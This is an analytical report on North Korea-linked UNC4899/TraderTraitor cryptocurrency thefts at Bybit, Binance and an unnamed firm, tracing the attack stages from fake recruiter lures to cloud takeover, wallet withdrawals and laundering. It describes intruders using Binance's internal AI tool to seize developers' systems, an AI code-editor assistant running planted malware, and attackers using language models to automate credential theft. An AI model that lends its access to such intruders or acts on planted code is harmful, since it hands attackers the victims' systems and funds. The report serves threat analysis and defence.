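In the thefts that investigators have described in most detail, UNC4899 got in when an engineer ran a malicious file, then used that engineer's access to reach the money. Such a theft has six stages: the hackers choose a target, deceive an engineer, gain a foothold on the engineer's computer, move into the company's cloud or build systems (which turn developers' code into running software), trigger or alter withdrawals, and launder the proceeds. Software exploits, which the group researched with Gemini, play almost no part in the public accounts.

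Three cases show how the stages fit together. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, a cryptocurrency firm that Google has not named lost several million dollars the same year, and Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for the Bybit and Binance thefts. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes the FBI's notice on Binance, which put the loss at "more than $6 billion". North Korea denies the Binance theft.

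The attribution of the middle case is weaker. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes it to UNC4899 with only "moderate confidence". An earlier edition, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons H2 2025 Report* (2025), expressed high confidence that UNC4899 is a North Korean group aligned with the Reconnaissance General Bureau. That judgement is about whom the group works for, so it doesn't strengthen the attribution of any single theft.

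### Finding and deceiving an engineer

The FBI's *North Korea Aggressively Targeting Crypto Industry with Well-Disguised Social Engineering Attacks* (2024) warned that North Korean hackers tailor their approaches to individual employees, and that even people who know security well can fall for them. The Binance theft shows how much preparation this can involve. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) summarised the incident report that the exchange published on 3 November.

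In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the hackers had learned what he was responsible for and whom he worked with, so even a break-in that Binance had caught helped them choose their next target. (The first victim may have been a matter of luck, since a tampered tool in search results can catch anyone who downloads it.)

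The hackers next targeted a colleague who was looking for a new job. In September, someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company wrote to him on a recruitment platform. He went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, before the hackers asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

UNC4899 had used simpler versions of this approach before. Mandiant investigated two thefts between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 in which the group offered freelance programming work, once over Telegram and once over LinkedIn. During one break-in, Google Cloud reported, the hackers kept chatting with the victim and asked about the victim's workstation and cloud systems. In the 2025 case at the unnamed firm, they invited a developer to collaborate on an open-source project. The developer downloaded the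 file to a personal device, then sent it to a work computer over AirDrop, Apple's wireless file-sharing feature.

In the Bybit theft, the hackers deceived a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and compromised the developer's computer. Google singled out this supply-chain method when it introduced the group.

None of these approaches is known to have required a software exploit. AI would suit the work, and UNC2970 and UNC1069 have used Gemini for similar purposes. But the three uses Google reported for UNC4899 do not include researching people or writing to them. Experts suspect the group of using AI for these tasks, but nobody has reported observing it. Constantin does not mention any AI-altered face or voice in the video call at Binance.

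### From one computer to the company's systems

At the unnamed firm, the developer opened the project in a code editor with an AI assistant and eventually ran the malicious program inside it. The program installed a backdoor disguised as a standard tool for managing cloud software. Google Cloud does not blame the assistant for running the code. The editor belonged to the victim, so its presence is not evidence that the hackers used AI.

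The hackers moved from the workstation into the firm's Google Cloud environment, probably by using the developer's logged-in sessions. They changed a security setting to bypass multi-factor authentication and reconfigured the firm's cloud software so that new copies would download a backdoor. They then obtained an access token belonging to the build system, which had much broader permissions than the developer, and used it to reach a program that handled customer information. There they found a database password that the firm had stored insecurely.

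Google Cloud wrote that the hackers did all this "without necessarily executing a kernel exploit" (an attack on a flaw in the core of the operating system). The wording leaves slight doubt about whether they used one, but the account explains the break-in well enough without it, because the hackers had administrator's powers and each step used a feature that a legitimate administrator might use.

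The two earlier thefts support this reading, because permissions held the hackers up in both. In the first, they had stolen valid credentials, but logging in also required a second check, and the legitimate users never approved the requests. The hackers got in only after discovering that their victim's account could turn this check off, and they turned it back on afterwards to avoid notice. In the second, on Amazon's cloud, company rules stopped them from using stolen keys for anything sensitive. They probably then stole session cookies, small files that websites use to recognize users who have already logged in.

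On 20 October, the hackers used the second Binance engineer's computer and one of the company's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, also reported the tool's role and added that Binance had since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers.

This is the clearest publicly reported use of AI in any of the group's thefts, but Constantin does not explain what the tool did, so its importance is unclear. A company assistant often has access to code, documents and other systems, and an intruder on an employee's computer may gain the same access. If that is what happened, the tool gave the hackers access, much as a stolen password would. If they instead had it find weaknesses or carry out steps for them, it gave them skill or saved them work. In either case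 the tool belonged to Binance, so the hackers had no account of their own that could be closed.

Hackers can also use their own language models at this stage. Google Cloud describes a 2025 attack that it does not link to UNC4899. The intruders used language models to automate the collection of credentials, and got from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud environment in less than 72 hours.

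The Binance hackers may have needed no exploit, but this is less certain. On 31 October, EconoTimes' *Binance Probe Covers New Vulnerabilities in Systems and Compromised Computer* (2026) reported that investigators were examining flaws in the exchange's systems but had not confirmed that any had been exploited. The attack sequence that Binance published three days later requires only malware and stolen credentials. However, Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had used a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces. It could also have destroyed evidence of an exploit or of malware written by an AI model.

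### Triggering the withdrawal

The hackers used a different method to take the money in each case. At Bybit, they altered the code of the web page on which staff approved transfers. The staff saw what looked like a routine transfer and approved a transaction that gave the hackers control of a wallet. Early reports of the theft were vague. Al-Monitor (2025) quoted the company's statement that attackers "exploited security protocols during a transaction", and BusinessWorld's *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025) reported that an attacker had gained control of a wallet holding the currency ether.

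One of the two earlier thefts worked in much the same way. After stealing the session cookies, the hackers replaced code on a website to trigger a transaction with another organisation's wallet. Google Cloud did not name the victim and put the loss at several million dollars, far less than Bybit lost, so this may have been a different attack.

At the unnamed firm in 2025, the hackers used the database password to reset the login details of several high-value accounts, then logged in as those customers and withdrew the money.

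At Binance they used stolen credentials to run a script against the wallet-signing service, which authorises transfers out of the exchange's wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, reported no sign that anyone had obtained a private key, the secret code that controls a wallet. The hackers didn't need one if they could make the service sign for them. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five hot (internet-connected) wallets, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies. EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that the analysis firm TRM Labs had traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments.

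No public account reports that the hackers used an exploit or AI at this stage. The withdrawals at Binance were so fast that the hackers must have automated them, which an ordinary script can do. An AI model could have helped write that script, or the altered web page at Bybit, and Google observed UNC4899 using Gemini for code. But nobody has connected any code from Gemini to these thefts.

### Laundering the proceeds

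After the Bybit theft, the FBI saw the hackers convert some of the stolen assets into bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses. After the Binance theft, the hackers converted the assets mainly into ether. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds.

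Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought that pace more likely came from an automated process overseen by people than from an AI agent. Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis, another analysis firm, said the procedures were in place beforehand, so the next step started as soon as a wallet received funds. Fixed rules are enough to automate that, and laundering doesn't require an exploit either.

Even if AI were found in use at this stage, UNC4899 might not be the one using it. Michael Barnhart, the first author of Mandiant's 2023 study and now at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds to Chinese money launderers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. Barnhart thinks observers mistake the launderers' transfers for North Korea's.

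By 3 November, exchanges and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the Binance money. The regime therefore probably earned much less from the theft than the headline figure, and the launderers' share reduces its income further.

### How much the group has taken

The most quoted percentages of cryptocurrency hack losses are for North Korea as a whole, not UNC4899 alone. According to TRM Labs, groups linked to the country took around 76% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in the first four months of 2026. Much of that came from two thefts in April, at KelpDAO and Drift Protocol. Chainalysis later put North Korea's share of reported hack losses in 2026 at 89%.

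Both firms measure the share of money lost, so neither figure shows that North Korea carried out most of the attacks. The rise from 76% to 89% is also weak evidence of a trend, because the figures come from different firms and cover different periods. Chainalysis published its figure just after the Binance theft, which is large enough to change any annual total. It also reported that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but one theft of $6.3 billion equals 34 thefts of $185 million.

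The thefts that the authorities have attributed to TraderTraitor give a rough minimum for UNC4899's own share, which neither firm's percentage measures. Besides Bybit and Binance, they include nearly $300 million from KelpDAO and the theft from DMM Bitcoin, which the National Police Agency, FBI and DC3's *Alert* valued at about 48.2 billion yen, or some $308 million. The four total a little over $8 billion. Chainalysis attributes more than $13 billion in losses since 2021 to suspected North Korean hackers, so the group would account for roughly three-fifths of that, most of it stolen in a single evening. These sums are the amounts taken, without subtracting anything later frozen or recovered.

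Some large thefts can for now be counted only toward North Korea's total, not UNC4899's. For example, the exchange Bitget blamed North Korean hackers for stealing more than $387 million from it in autumn 2026, but that does not show that UNC4899 was responsible.

### The claim that AI helped in 2026

On 2 November 2026, Bloomberg quoted security experts who believed that North Korean hackers were using AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Constantin (2026) states this as fact in the headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, but makes clear in the article that nobody has confirmed it and that Bloomberg reported it as the experts' assessment.

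Their main reason was that recent attacks had become more complex and precise. According to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs said TraderTraitor's recent techniques pointed to extensive use of AI. Park Seong-su of the security company Zscaler said AI can reduce the expertise and time an operation requires. Bloomberg also cited an April TRM Labs report on attacks that involved weeks of targeted manipulation. Researchers suggested that AI may have helped in those attacks, alongside face-to-face meetings with the targets.

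Carlsen's judgement deserves some weight because TRM Labs follows these thefts closely, but the articles do not say which techniques he based it on. Park was describing what AI makes possible, which is not evidence that the group used it. A model also could not take a person's place at any in-person meetings. The group has been active since at least 2020, so practice could also explain why its attacks have become more complex and precise.

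The timing of the theft at Binance is not evidence that AI made the group faster. The theft came about two months after the recruiter's first message and about five months after the first infection. In one of the thefts that Mandiant investigated in 2024 and 2025, the hackers withdrew several million dollars within days of first writing to the victim. The comparison is rough because Binance was a much harder target.

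The group's size is a better reason to think AI could matter to it. EconoTimes reports an estimate that TraderTraitor may have only about a dozen members. If so, AI would help them a great deal with messages, background research and code, particularly when they have to keep several false identities going for weeks. Google saw the group using Gemini in 2025, so it would be surprising if its members had stopped using AI altogether by 2026, but it is much less clear that they needed AI to steal from Binance.

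### What an exploit would change

In the documented cases, the hackers could get in only after someone ran malicious code. The attacks on edge devices and browsers that Google inferred from the group's questions could work without that step. A browser exploit still needs someone to open a web page, but the hackers would not have to deceive anyone if they had taken over a site that engineers already visit.

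Defences that depend on employees' caution would be less effective against such attacks. Companies can warn their engineers about coding tests from strangers, and Google Cloud recommends restricting AirDrop and similar services on work devices. Neither measure helps against a flaw in a VPN gateway, and employees would have no suspicious recruiter messages to report. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so the hackers presumably fail often. A reliable exploit might raise their success rate.

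How often hackers rely on exploits depends on which break-ins are counted. Google Cloud reported that attackers got into its cloud environments through flaws in third-party software in 44.5% of cases in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. The same report includes figures from Mandiant's investigations across major cloud and online software services, where attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in only 2% of cases and weaknesses involving logins and identities played a part in 83%. The Google Cloud cases include many opportunists who look for unpatched software and use it to mine cryptocurrency. UNC4899's known thefts look much more like the Mandiant cases.

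An exploit would also only get the hackers in. They would still have to find credentials, get past the permission checks that held them up in the two earlier thefts, and reach a system that can move money. A browser exploit would probably suit them better than one for an edge device, because it could give them direct access to the computer of an engineer already logged in to the company's cloud.

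The group also has a practical reason to keep deceiving people. An exploit loses most of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw and customers install the update, but a hacker posing as a recruiter, once exposed, only has to change the name and company. It would make sense to save a working exploit for an exchange whose engineers don't respond to recruiters.
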